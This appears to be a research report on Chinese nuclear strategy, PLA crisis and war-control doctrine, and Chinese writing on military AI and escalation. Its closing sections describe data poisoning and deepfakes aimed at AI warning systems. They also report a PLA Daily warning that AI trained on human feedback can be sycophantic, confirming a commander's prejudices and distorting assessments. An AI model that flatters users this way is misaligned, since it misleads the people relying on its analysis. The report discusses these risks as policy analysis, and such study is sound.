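The PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020) explains how such displays should work. It counts coercion as a form of deterrence, since both make the opponent submit to the deterrer's will. According to the chapter, deterrence requires strength, the determination to use it, and a way of communicating both. Deterrence acts on the opponent's psychology and decision-making, and works better when the opponent expects greater losses. The chapter adds that deterrence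 can achieve political goals directly under certain conditions, and that in peacetime it can help create "a favorable internal and external environment for national development".

The same authors add qualifications that weaken the case for a large nuclear arsenal. Both sides must reason in similar ways, for instance by wanting to avoid war and limit their losses. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that a state can hardly use them in a real war, and nuclear threats become less credible when both sides can retaliate. The authors consider conventional deterrence more controllable and more credible for political purposes. This reasoning may well favor spending on accurate conventional missiles over nuclear ones in silos.

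Foreign readers have also found restraint in the 2013 edition. UCS (2015), a Union of Concerned Scientists paper that translates and discusses key passages, concludes that the book reaffirms a very limited role for nuclear weapons. Jamestown, a Washington research foundation, quotes the book's statement that a nuclear counterattack is the "sole form" in which China would use nuclear forces in combat. But the book also describes nuclear weapons as an expression of a country's comprehensive power and scientific level, and as irreplaceable for securing major-power status. These positions are compatible because the book gives nuclear weapons a narrow role in combat but a broad one in politics.

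### Why strength and not reassurance

The leadership's view depends on how it explains American hostility. Zhao thinks Xi's speeches and writings suggest that he is a structural realist, someone who believes states behave as they do mainly because of how power is distributed among them. The state news agency Xinhua explained Xi's thinking this way: "The more we develop and grow, the more resistance and pressure we will encounter". On this account, the United States tolerated China's growth for decades because the gap in power between them was too wide to worry about. It became hostile as the gap narrowed, and as China draws level it may become desperate enough to incite an uprising or start a war. China's safest course is then to get through the dangerous period quickly by becoming stronger.

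American experts reply that China's economic growth began to slow in 2010, while American fear of China increased from about 2015. They put more weight on China's own conduct, such as building military bases on artificial islands and tightening repression at home. The timing suggests that power alone is too simple an explanation, but it is not decisive, because a slowing economy can still catch up with a larger one. Zhao adds that Chinese officials cannot properly test whether China's conduct is the cause, because the political system does not allow them to discuss growing authoritarianism or assertiveness, even internally.

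If American hostility comes from the distribution of power, promises of good behaviour will do little to reduce it. Wang Jisi, a foreign policy scholar at Peking University, says the most common Chinese view is that Washington will not change its approach "unless and until China's national power exceeds that of the United States". Mao similarly said that Americans showed a little reason only when they had no other choice. Cui Tiankai, China's ambassador in Washington from 2013 to 2021, has blamed American hostility on deep-rooted racism.

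These explanations lead to different expectations. If the United States is hostile because the gap is narrowing, it should become less hostile once it accepts that the change is irreversible. If it is hostile because of racism or a culture of domination, greater Chinese strength might restrain American behaviour but would not end the hostility, so China could never safely stop competing. Chinese writers often use both explanations without choosing between them.

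Xi also tells officials to practise "bottom-line thinking", which means always preparing for the worst case. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned the leadership that China faced its worst international environment since the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and should prepare for armed confrontation with the United States. Officials who think this way will find it hard to accept Wu Riqiang's first strike uncertainty as enough, because they will want to know what happens if an attacker is confident of destroying every Chinese weapon anyway.

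Finally, the leadership assumes that Chinese weapons are stabilising by nature. In November 2021 Xi told Biden that the Chinese people "do not have the gene in their blood" for invading others or pursuing hegemony. By this reasoning, China cannot be an aggressor, so its weapons can only restrain aggressors. The specialists, however, call a weapon stabilising only if it preserves its owner's ability to retaliate without threatening the other side's.

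The two views would lead to different responses if the United States deployed more missiles in answer to China's silos. A specialist could ask whether the silos had provoked the deployment. Someone who shared the leadership's assumption would see an aggressor refusing to be restrained, and would want more silos. Zhao quotes a general account of this problem by Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard University, in which a state that believes its rival knows it is harmless takes the rival's precautions as proof of aggression.

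### From new missiles to American restraint

As Zhao reconstructs it, the leadership's theory is that China's missile buildup will lead to a calmer relationship with the United States. Foreign intelligence services would notice the buildup, and Washington would revise its view of the balance of power. It would then expect confrontation to be more damaging, and so ease its military and political pressure on China.

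Speed matters to the first step because the weapons are meant to send a message about China's rise. China can build missile silos much faster than submarines or bombers, especially given its experience with large construction projects. Zhao takes the choice of silos as evidence that China cared more about adding missiles quickly than about the better survivability of mobile ones. But a planner concerned only with retaliation might also have chosen silos, because several hundred of them give an attacker several hundred more targets to destroy.

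The message has to reach Washington, yet China denied that it was significantly expanding its arsenal. Zhao argues that the denials deflected diplomatic pressure and gained time, while Beijing remained confident that American satellites would detect the buildup. This is consistent with the 2020 textbook, in which deterrence fails unless the opponent learns of one's strength. On this account, China could also impress American intelligence analysts without having to defend a buildup in public. No official could confirm the account without withdrawing the denials, which habitual military secrecy would explain just as well.

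In this view, American officials who see the new forces should conclude that China's rise is inevitable and that containment is futile. China has tried to create a similar impression by showing off home-grown technology to persuade Washington that export controls will not stop its progress. The nuclear buildup is also meant to cause fear, because a collision between warships or a blockade of Taiwan could grow into a nuclear war, and a larger Chinese arsenal makes that prospect worse for the United States.

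The last step, from fear of war to milder policies in general, is the most ambitious. It makes more sense if military and political disputes are hard to separate, as Zhao says they are for Beijing. Zhao illustrates how the connection might work with examples that do not come from Chinese plans. China could raise military tension around Taiwan until Washington discouraged senior American officials from visiting the island. If China felt that the United States was attacking its political system, it could intercept American ships and aircraft more aggressively, or refuse arms control talks until the attacks stopped. The *Science of Military Strategy* is compatible with these examples, since it claims a right to use military means when China's development interests are under threat.

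China wants the United States to respect its "core interests", but it is difficult to say what would count as success. The term once meant sovereignty over Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. An official declaration in 2011 extended it to the political system, social stability and the conditions for economic development. Chinese officials have suggested that American criticism of human rights and controls on technology exports violate these interests, but they have not specified what the United States should do instead.

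A planner can at least try to calculate how many warheads would survive an attack, but has no way to calculate how many it would take to make Washington respect China. If American pressure continues after the buildup, a believer in the theory can always conclude that the arsenal is still too small. Zhao thinks this vagueness makes it harder to curb excessive spending on nuclear weapons.

### Counter-nuclear coercion and the best case for the theory

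Li Bin, one of the specialists, has long made a related argument that believing they have nuclear superiority over China can embolden Americans in foreign and security policy generally. For example, an American president who expected China to back down before any nuclear exchange could take a harder line in a dispute over fishing waters. Li concludes that a wish to limit this effect strongly influenced even China's traditional nuclear policy, which he calls "counter-nuclear coercion".

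Li's argument supports part of the leadership's theory. Li accepts that nuclear forces influence politics well short of war, and that American perceptions are what count. But Li wants to take away an American advantage, and a force that could reliably retaliate might be enough to do that. According to Zhao, Xi expects more from his missiles, including American restraint in matters that have little to do with nuclear threats.

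The best argument for the leadership's view is that American leaders who overrate their advantage may push China into a confrontation that neither government wants. A visible buildup in peacetime would correct that misjudgement more safely than a crisis would. China would not have to make explicit threats, because American officials could see for themselves that a clash had become more dangerous.

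Defenders of the buildup can also argue that China already tried restraint by keeping a small arsenal for decades, and that the United States still never clearly acknowledged that the two countries were mutually vulnerable. They can also cite Russia, since many Chinese experts seem to have concluded that Vladimir Putin's nuclear exercises, missile tests and veiled threats limited NATO's military support for Ukraine and moderated the economic and political pressure on Russia. This precedent is attractive to people who already doubt that the United States responds to persuasion.

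The Russian example supports some parts of the theory better than others. Western governments had reason to fear that sending certain weapons to Ukraine would draw them into a war with a nuclear power, but they have no comparable reason to fear that restricting chip sales would do so. The example also does not show that Russia gained from having a larger arsenal rather than from being more willing to make threats with the one it had.

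### What Chinese sources confirm

The leaders' own words provide ample evidence that they see nuclear weapons as political instruments. Xi's call for worst-case preparation is also well documented. The evidence that the leaders believe a larger arsenal will make the United States more conciliatory is weaker. It consists of Sun's second-hand account, one anonymous source and the opinions of experts who may not know what Xi thinks.

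Chinese writing on deterrence partly supports Zhao's account. The authors whom Kaufman and Waidelich surveyed say that deterrence should go beyond containing an immediate crisis and establish long-term stability that favours China's security and development, an aim close to static deterrence. But they mostly attribute China's military modernisation to threats to its ability to retaliate. Zhao could answer that they are giving reasons specialists would accept rather than those that motivated Xi.

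The fullest recent official statement is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025. It strongly supports the claim that the leadership sees Chinese power as stabilising in itself. The paper says, "A stronger Chinese military always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces", and the word "always" allows no exception for Chinese weapons that might be destabilising. It also says that modernising China's nuclear forces safeguards global strategic stability as well as China's own security, and it blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for seeking "absolute strategic superiority".

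Parts of the white paper fit Li's idea of counter-nuclear coercion. The paper says that China developed nuclear weapons to deal with "nuclear threats and blackmail", and that its forces should deter others from threatening to use nuclear weapons as well as from using them.

The white paper contradicts the part of Zhao's reconstruction about using nuclear weapons for wider political leverage. China's State Council Information Office says the weapons are "not intended to threaten other countries" and that China keeps its capabilities at the minimum level that national security requires. It uses Jiang's old phrase, "lean and effective". Its account of nuclear policy does not mention great power status or strategic counterbalance.

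The omission proves little, because a government that hoped to gain political leverage from its arsenal would have good reason not to say so in a document meant to reassure foreigners. The drafters also argue that openness about intentions is more useful at present than openness about forces. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust 2025) warns that the document may disappoint readers who hoped to learn more about the arsenal and the thinking behind it, and adds that such transparency was never likely.

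Statements from 2026 do not settle whether China's leaders believe that greater strength brings stability. The newspaper commentary on China's submarine missile test in July had a headline that translates as "The stronger China's strategic nuclear forces, the better guaranteed regional peace is". This sums up the leadership's supposed belief, but it came from a newspaper, not a leader. Xi's proposal in May for "constructive strategic stability" described much the same goal, but the Chinese readout did not mention nuclear weapons and does not show whether Xi thinks the arsenal helped.

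## The military planners' view: crises and wars can be controlled

The PLA has to plan for a confrontation in case Chinese strength fails to restrain the United States. Its doctrine for this is war control, the deliberate management of a war's outbreak, scale, pace and end. Wang Xixin, a PLA lieutenant general, wrote in 2014 that it means "using the minimum cost to safeguard national interests". Wang applied it to the crisis before a war, the fighting, and the restoration of order afterwards.

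Two American studies describe the doctrine as it stood about a decade ago. *Managing Conflict* (Kaufman and Hartnett, 2016) draws on more than two dozen PLA texts about conventional conflict. *War Control* (Laird, 2017) also covers nuclear, space and cyber operations, but Laird does not read Chinese and relied on translated passages. Alison Kaufman's chapter in the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Modernizing Deterrence* (2023) extends the account to the 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*. Kaufman found that it differed only slightly from the 2015 and 2017 editions on escalation.

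Western strategists mostly want to limit wars between nuclear powers because they fear nuclear catastrophe. On Laird's reading, PLA writers worry more that a local war could derail the economy and so endanger the Communist Party's rule. These writers thought total war unlikely because they expected a long period of relative peace. Xi's instruction to prepare for the worst case makes that expectation harder to hold.

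### From peace to war

PLA writers commonly divide the path from peace to total war into six stages, which fall into three groups.

| State | Stages | Aim of control | Use of the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-war | Peace, crisis | Prevent a crisis or settle it quickly | Patrols, exercises, displays of weapons |
| Quasi-war | Military crisis, armed conflict | Avoid war and prepare to win one | Closed sea areas, warning strikes, some fighting |
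| War | Local war, total war | Win at the lowest cost | As much force as the political goals require |

Quasi-war can include fighting that the PLA does not regard as war. In 2016 a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences gave American freedom-of-navigation operations in the South China Sea as an example of unarmed quasi-war. By that standard, China and the United States have been in and out of quasi-war for years. Kaufman and Hartnett found that PLA writers do not specify where quasi-war ends and war begins.

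Chinese military planners think that once a war starts, commanders should limit its objectives, targets, methods, area and duration. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says a local war should make the enemy compromise without threatening its existence. It also warns against expanding the political goals when the fighting goes well.

One of their examples was NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. NATO first struck air defences and headquarters, then communications, fuel depots and bridges, and finally field units, power supplies and industry, until Yugoslavia accepted its terms. But Yugoslavia could not bomb NATO's capitals in return, so the campaign is a poor guide to controlling a war against a nuclear power.

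### Crisis as danger and opportunity

The same editors called a crisis both a risk and a chance to solve problems that are too difficult in normal times. They advised against causing trouble when there is none, but praised Mao for using the 1959 crisis in Tibet to bring forward reforms planned for 1963. The 2020 edition lists the Cuban missile crisis, the Suez crisis and several Taiwan Strait crises as dangerous episodes that led to a new strategic balance.

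Two analysts at the PLA's National Defense University, Zhao Ziyu and Zhao Jingfang, went further and recommended sometimes provoking a small conflict to prevent a larger crisis later. Kaufman and Hartnett could not establish how many officers agreed. The milder belief that escalation can be useful is easier to find. CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* quotes a 2018 article by Chen Xiancai: "Crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict." *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Kamphausen, 2023) concludes that Beijing probably sees crises as opportunities to change the status quo in its favour.

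Zhao and Zhao argue for firm early action because a crisis moves quickly and a government that waits loses control of events. If it acts at once, its show of strength should persuade the opponent to look for a compromise. If the opponent presses on anyway, Zhao and Zhao would accept combat as a further deterrent, because a small battle may "stop a large war". They would also use limited military action to find out how far the opponent will go.

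PLA writers recommend restraint too. Several prefer diplomacy and give military force a supporting role. In 2007, two writers at the National Defense University advised keeping troops well away from the other side's to prevent accidental clashes. According to the PLA's encyclopedia, coercive measures short of violence can make a crisis worse.

### Seizing the initiative

In the 2013 edition, PLA writers call for opening any war with a quick, violent attack that surprises the enemy, destroys the system through which it fights and breaks its will. They regard this as a form of control because a short war has less time to spread. They also say China should put off a war until it is ready to win, which assumes it can choose when to fight.

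Three officers at an army command academy described two good moments to attack early, while the enemy is still assembling its forces and when there are clear signs that it is about to invade. The PLA has a principle of attacking only after being attacked, but these officers treated it as a rule about strategy, which left room for offensive operations very early in the fighting. According to Kaufman, PLA scholars also disagree about what counts as the enemy's first strike, and some may include political or economic acts. A declaration of independence by Taiwan could then justify a Chinese attack that other governments would call the start of the war.

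Not every text puts speed first. A 2012 textbook on joint campaigns told officers not to overreact to a "powerful enemy's military intervention" and to keep the ability to respond after the enemy strikes first. American doctrine also contains a phase called "seize the initiative", as Laird acknowledges. After the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet strategists came to believe that a crisis needs pauses in military movement so that governments can negotiate. Pausing is difficult for a military that depends on surprise, and the Chinese and American militaries share this difficulty.

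### Ending a war

Liu Shenyang, a lieutenant general, told commanders to ask whether China had achieved its political objectives, created a favourable strategic situation and put itself in a good position to protect its interests. If so, he said, they should press the enemy to stop. In a stalemate they should seek a favourable agreement, and if they were being defeated they should end the war with as little loss as possible.

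The 2013 edition cites China's border wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 as wars that China rightly stopped once it had achieved its main goals. According to the 2020 edition, if the PLA has lost the initiative but can quickly reverse the situation, it should attack violently and then look for a political settlement. If it cannot, it should stop fighting and use diplomacy to reduce its losses.

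However, PLA authors permit compromise only on secondary matters and reject surrender on questions of principle. Taiwan is the clearest such question, so the advice on accepting a loss is least useful in a war over Taiwan, the war the PLA is most likely to fight against the United States. The 2013 edition also says that a weaker side may do better to prolong a war, so China might not stop fighting if it were losing.

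### When a warning looks like an attack

During a dispute over Taiwan, the PLA might close part of the strait, disperse its missile launchers and jam some American satellites. Chinese commanders may intend these steps as a warning within quasi-war. An American commander would see that the same steps make a surprise attack easier, and would know that PLA doctrine prizes surprise. If the Americans then move aircraft and ships to safer positions, Chinese commanders could interpret this as the enemy assembling its forces, which is one of the two moments recommended for an early attack.

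Intelligence may not show whether China intends to attack. In 2006 Lonnie Henley, an American defence intelligence officer, wrote that large troop movements and nuclear mobilisation were among the few visible signs of a coming attack, but were also likely in any serious crisis, even if Beijing did not intend to attack.

PLA writers increase the risk by treating some attacks as mild. Several argued that cyber and electronic attacks kill fewer people than bombing and would not overly provoke the enemy. The 2013 edition advises using military deterrence in space and computer networks to "smash" the enemy's command systems, and lists this among the preparations for war. An American president who lost contact with forces in the Pacific would probably see it as an attack.

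Researchers disagree about how far PLA writers understand this problem. Laird found no direct discussion of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict widens although neither side intended it to. Kaufman and Hartnett, who read more widely, found growing awareness that a deliberate act can cause such escalation, but no author who connected the danger to the PLA's own operating principles. Some of the silence may be deliberate, since a military that relies on threats in space and cyberspace has little reason to publicise how dangerous it thinks those threats are.

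Kaufman describes PLA planners as "uncertainty averse" more than risk averse. They will accept a danger they believe they have measured, so they try to calculate an opponent's likely response to each possible action, and some hope that AI will remove human error from the calculation. The calculation requires accurate knowledge of the other side's values and intentions. Chinese analysts, however, tend to interpret almost any American military action as an attempt to contain China, and better computers will not correct that assumption if planners build it into the calculation.

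### Nuclear signalling

The 2004 *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, once a secret textbook, describes how the Second Artillery, now called the Rocket Force, can threaten an enemy without firing on it. The force sends an escalating series of nuclear signals. It begins with pressure through the media and then raises the readiness of its weapons. It can display its strength, move missile units where the enemy will see them, and hold launch exercises. The last step is "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold".

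Laird links such sequences to a PLA idea called "inexorable momentum". Each step is meant to convince the enemy that China will use decisive force unless the enemy backs down. A 2015 textbook from the National Defense University has a similar list of eight methods, including attacks on the enemy's information systems. The textbook does not discuss the risk that these signals may convince the enemy that China is already committed to an attack, and so lead the enemy to strike first.

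Lowering the threshold would mean threatening nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack. The manual gives four situations in which the missile force could ask the leadership to do this:

- The enemy threatens conventional strikes on China's nuclear facilities, including power stations.
- The enemy threatens targets whose destruction would endanger large numbers of people, such as major dams.
- The enemy threatens heavy conventional strikes on the capital or other major cities.
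- China is losing a conventional war so badly that its survival is in danger.

Whether this breaches China's no-first-use pledge depends on whether the pledge covers threats as well as use. China would be threatening to use nuclear weapons first, since the enemy in all four situations has used only conventional weapons. To make the threat believable, it would have to prepare its missiles as if it meant to fire them. One argument that this does not breach the pledge is that the manual lowers the threshold for nuclear coercion but not for nuclear use. The decision would also rest with political leaders, who could make the threat without intending to carry it out. The PLA encyclopedia, published three years after the manual, prohibits being the first to use weapons of mass destruction in an armed conflict.

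The second reading fits the wording better, and under it China still pledges not to fire nuclear weapons first. But it makes the pledge much less reassuring, because if China can threaten first use as a bluff, a foreign government has no safe way to tell whether a threat is real.

Some Chinese strategists wanted to do more than bluff. Between about 2008 and 2010, they debated whether precise conventional attacks on a country's forces could be devastating enough that the country should treat them as nuclear attacks. By the early 2020s, according to Kaufman and Waidelich, Chinese experts reported that the vast majority of their colleagues still supported no first use. A small debate continued over whether this policy would always be enough to deter attack.

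### Confidence below the nuclear threshold

*Dangerous Confidence?* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2019) is the fullest study of how Chinese experts think a conventional war might turn nuclear. It draws on Chinese-language texts and interviews with members of China's strategic community. The experts were confident that a war with the United States would stay conventional, but much less confident that anyone could limit a nuclear war once it had begun.

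The study found the same pattern in China's doctrine and forces. The operational doctrine described retaliatory strikes but contained no clear plan for limited nuclear use, and China had no tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Leaders who expect any nuclear use to become unlimited have a strong reason not to start a nuclear exchange.

Cunningham and Fravel offer three explanations for these views. First, China had long kept its nuclear strategy separate from its conventional strategy, so few people had to think about how one kind of war might become the other. Second, China's strategic community had organisational biases. Third, China had other ways to pressure a strong enemy, including conventional missiles and attacks in space and cyberspace.

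American experts tended to worry more than their Chinese counterparts that a conventional war would turn nuclear by accident, but to be more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. This mismatch is dangerous. Chinese commanders might take a step in a conventional war without seeing its nuclear risks. Washington might then use one or two nuclear weapons, expecting a limited reply, against a government that did not believe a nuclear war could stay limited.

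The Chinese view was probably never unanimous. A 2012 encyclopedia of China's missile force listed several wartime purposes for nuclear deterrence, including stopping a limited nuclear war from becoming a full-scale one. Listing that purpose implies a belief that it was at least possible.

### Pressure without nuclear weapons

Fiona Cunningham develops the point about other kinds of pressure in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), which examines how a country can fight for limited aims without causing a nuclear war. Other countries have mostly relied on threats to use nuclear weapons first or on conventional forces strong enough to win outright. China has relied more on cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles, an approach Cunningham calls "strategic substitution". Cunningham argues that when crises with the United States exposed the weakness of China's existing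 forces, China turned to these weapons as a quick way to make believable threats.

The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* shows how this could work in space. It calls for China to develop offensive weapons, reveal that it has them and make clear that it is willing to use them. If the enemy still escalates, China could carry out limited attacks as a warning or punishment. These attacks would do serious military harm without breaking China's nuclear pledge.

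Cyber threats are harder to use this way. The same editors note that if an enemy does not launch a large cyberattack, China cannot tell whether its threats or its defences were the reason. An enemy is also unlikely to fear a cyber weapon it has never seen, but once China reveals the weapon, the enemy can fix the weakness the weapon exploits.

These weapons are attractive mainly because they give leaders more choices before they reach a nuclear decision. But Kaufman and Waidelich report that Chinese authors increasingly worry that non-nuclear attacks can themselves have strategic effects. An attack in space or cyberspace could weaken a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and each side might blame the other for striking first. Relying on these weapons instead of nuclear threats could therefore still create a danger of nuclear war.

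### Options for limited nuclear retaliation

Since *Dangerous Confidence?* appeared, American officials have reported growing Chinese interest in retaliating with a small number of nuclear weapons, or with less powerful ones. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military connect this interest to Taiwan. In 2018 the United States announced a low-yield warhead for its submarine-launched missiles. According to the Pentagon, by the end of that year some in China had begun to worry that the United States would use low-yield weapons against a fleet invading Taiwan. Commentators in official Chinese media called for the ability to respond in proportion.

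If China had only large warheads, it could respond to such an attack by destroying an American city and expect to lose its own cities in return, or it could do nothing and probably lose the war. With a smaller weapon, it could instead strike an American base in the Pacific. The prospect of a proportionate reply might also deter Washington from using a nuclear weapon, since American planners could no longer hope that China would find retaliation too dangerous.

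The best physical evidence is the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and is accurate enough to hit a particular military target. The Pentagon considers it the Chinese missile most likely to receive a low-yield warhead. A larger arsenal also makes limited retaliation more practical, because China could fire a few weapons and still keep many in reserve.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. The DF-26 entered service before the reported change in thinking, and it needs to be accurate for conventional strikes anyway. China has not acknowledged having a low-yield warhead for it. In 2023, Kaufman still found PLA authors less confident about controlling a war once nuclear weapons of any size were involved, and described a change of mind as a future possibility.

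The most likely explanation is that China is acquiring the means for limited retaliation before its strategists have agreed that a nuclear war could stay limited. Limited retaliation would be consistent with no first use, because China would be responding to an American nuclear attack. But the old belief that nuclear war could not be controlled gave Chinese leaders a reason never to start one. If new weapons lead them to believe that it can be controlled, that reason will weaken.

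## Chinese writing on military AI and nuclear escalation

PLA planners expected to control a crisis by measuring its dangers and acting early, but most Chinese authors who write about military AI and escalation think AI will make crises harder to control. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare. Almost every article that discussed escalation reached this conclusion, and most of the authors worked for the PLA or the Chinese defence industry.

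The same institutions are enthusiastic about AI. The PLA is preparing for "intelligentised warfare", its term for warfare that uses AI throughout sensing, decision-making and weapons. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology work, predicted that AI would lead to "a profound military revolution". On 30 July 2026, Xi told the Politburo, the party's leading body, that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

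### The surveys and their limits

Foreign readers know this literature mainly through a handful of surveys. An early one, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorted the arguments in 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, written by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These experts expected AI to improve the detection and targeting of military forces, but also to undermine strategic stability, most often by causing miscalculation or weakening a country's ability to retaliate. They tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes citing outdated projections. CSET compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

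Bresnick, who also works at CSET, studied the articles' discussion of escalation and compared it with Chinese crisis doctrine. The articles are academic work and lack the authority of PLA guidance.

Two other surveys show the range of opinion better than they measure it. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) is an annotated bibliography compiled for the European Leadership Network, a research group. It translates passages from Chinese publications, groups them by argument, and finds Chinese experts divided over whether AI is stabilising or destabilising. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, published by Jamestown in 2025, draws on journals and the military press but does not describe how its author chose them. It finds an active debate over the threat to China's nuclear forces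 and the use of AI in early warning.

Two policy briefs cover more recent views, though neither uses a defined sample. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University finds in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2025) that Chinese strategists consider AI "a double-edged sword". In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) makes a self-described preliminary assessment of recent Chinese articles and reports low trust in AI for nuclear command, but general confidence that nuclear-armed states can preserve strategic stability.

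A 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University and a 2021 PLA Daily article each appear in several of these surveys, so the surveys are less independent than they look. Chinese authors also borrow from abroad. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose list of nuclear uses for AI follows a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. When Chinese and American experts name the same dangers, they may have reached that conclusion separately or read the same articles.

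### Finding missiles and submarines

To destroy mobile missiles, an attacker has to find them in huge numbers of satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals. AI can sort through these much faster than human analysts, and might send a launcher's position to a conventional missile before the launcher moves. China would then be less sure how many of its weapons would survive an attack.

Chen and Zhu argued that AI can be dangerous without destroying a country's ability to retaliate, because weakening the credibility of retaliation is enough. According to Saalman (2026) in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, they reasoned that leaders who doubt that their weapons would survive are under more pressure to strike first. Such leaders might instead develop more dangerous weapons, they argued, and the resulting arms race could push governments into deploying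 unsafe AI. Chen and Zhu suggested that a threatened country could attack the enemy's sensors, feed misleading data to its AI or use deception to hide its own forces. They conceded that these remedies would make misjudgement more likely.

In 2021, the PLA Daily warned of a more direct threat from drone swarms, which it said could get through layered air defences to attack missiles, command posts and warning systems before China could retaliate. The attacker would then have "unilaterally assured destruction", the ability to destroy its enemy without being destroyed in return.

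Other Chinese scholars think these fears are exaggerated. A 2020 journal article cited by China Brief points out that drones with conventional explosives cannot easily destroy hardened silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Mobile launchers can hide in mountain caves. One group quoted by Su and Yuan concludes that AI will mainly affect conventional war for the foreseeable future, because it cannot fundamentally change how many nuclear weapons survive an attack or get past defences.

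Chinese experts disagree most sharply about submarines. Some expect cheap unmanned underwater vehicles to monitor the narrow passages that missile submarines must use, and then follow the submarines out to sea. Sceptics reply that nobody could deploy enough vehicles to cover the ocean.

Both sides could be right. In a hypothetical example, suppose each vehicle can detect a submarine up to 5 kilometres away. Covering a circle of open ocean 4,000 kilometres in radius would take at least 640,000 vehicles, but a line across a strait 200 kilometres wide would take only 20. Submarines could therefore stay hard to find in the open ocean even if the passages into it became easy to watch. This would matter more to China, which has six missile submarines to the United States' 14 and relies more on such passages.

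China's behaviour suggests that its planners do not fully accept the sceptics' argument. According to American research that Yuan quotes, China has already put advanced sensors in the ocean and in space, and eventually aims to track American submarines worldwide.

### Faster decisions

AI shortens the time between seeing an enemy move and responding to it. A commander with a faster system can act before the enemy is ready, so the enemy has to speed up too. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, calls the result "strategic time pressure". As fighting becomes too fast for people to keep up with, leaders feel compelled to hand more decisions to machines.

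Experts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, quoted by Bresnick, expect large-scale military use of AI to make crises more uncertain and harder to control. Authors affiliated with the PLA Air Force agree. Their view conflicts with the doctrine of war control, which depends on the opponent having time to back down. If American systems identify a Chinese warning strike and recommend a response within seconds, the fighting may have moved on before either government has understood the message.

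Speed could lead to nuclear use if leaders believe that waiting means losing their weapons. Chen and Zhu describe a choice between attacking too early and losing the war. PLA planners had treated speed as a way to keep a war short, but that works only when the enemy is slower. If both militaries were equally fast, neither would gain an advantage and both would have less time to think.

### Cyberattack on nuclear command and control

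AI can search software for unknown flaws and write malicious code that changes itself to avoid detection. Chinese analysts fear that an enemy could use these abilities to disable the computers and communications that China needs to order retaliation. They point out that the United States has reportedly used cyberattacks against North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Jiang adds that the United States has long been interested in stopping missiles before launch ("left of launch"), partly by hacking the systems that control them.

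Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology explained in 2021 how such an attack could lead to nuclear war. A government that suddenly loses contact with some of its missile units cannot quickly tell who caused the failure or whether a nuclear strike will follow. If it plans to launch on warning, it may have only minutes to find out. A terrorist group or a third country could cause the same confusion through what Chinese authors call "smart intrusions".

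AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws. Some Chinese authors therefore expect a continuing race in which each side looks for weaknesses in the other's nuclear systems while fixing its own. Analysts writing in a Chinese intelligence journal recommended backup networks and designs that are harder for outsiders to map. These steps would help China withstand an attack without having to identify the attacker immediately.

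### Corrupted or misread warnings

A warning system that uses AI learns to recognize an attack from examples. No country has examples of a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to rely on tests, simulations and related events. One Chinese author cited by China Brief warns that the shortage of good data could make AI unreliable for nuclear warning. An enemy could make the problem worse by planting misleading information in the training data, a tactic called data poisoning. It could also circulate deepfakes, such as a forged recording of an American general ordering an attack.

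Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system flags 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events. The table shows the results for 100,000 events under two assumptions about how common attacks are.

| Share of events that are real attacks | Real attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
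|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |

An alarm from the same system is probably false in the first case and probably true in the second. Nobody can measure how likely an American attack is during a crisis, so the system's users have to assume a figure. Chinese analysts who already interpret most American military activity as hostile would tend to choose the higher one.

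Authors quoted by Su and Yuan add that officers may find it hard to stop a false alarm once a system has issued it. A mistaken warning could then lead China to prepare its missiles or even launch them. Poisoned data might also hide a real attack.

### Excessive trust in machine advice

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cyberspace governance, worries that officers will not understand how AI in nuclear control systems reaches its conclusions. In an emergency, this could lead them to doubt correct advice. One article in Su and Yuan's collection predicts that people are unlikely to believe a system that cannot explain an instruction.

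In June 2026 the PLA Daily warned about the opposite problem, sycophancy, which is the tendency of generative AI to tell users what they want to hear. According to the South China Morning Post, the PLA Daily said that training on human feedback could lead a system to confirm a commander's prejudices, distort its assessments and ignore alternatives. If a commander who already suspected an American attack asked whether the evidence supported that suspicion, the system might confidently say that it did. Models built to conform with party ideology could also distort intelligence analysis, Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns.

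Better explanations would help an officer who trusts an AI system too little, but a persuasive explanation could make a sycophantic system more dangerous. An independent check by people who have not seen the system's answer would help with both problems, though there may not be time for one after a nuclear warning.

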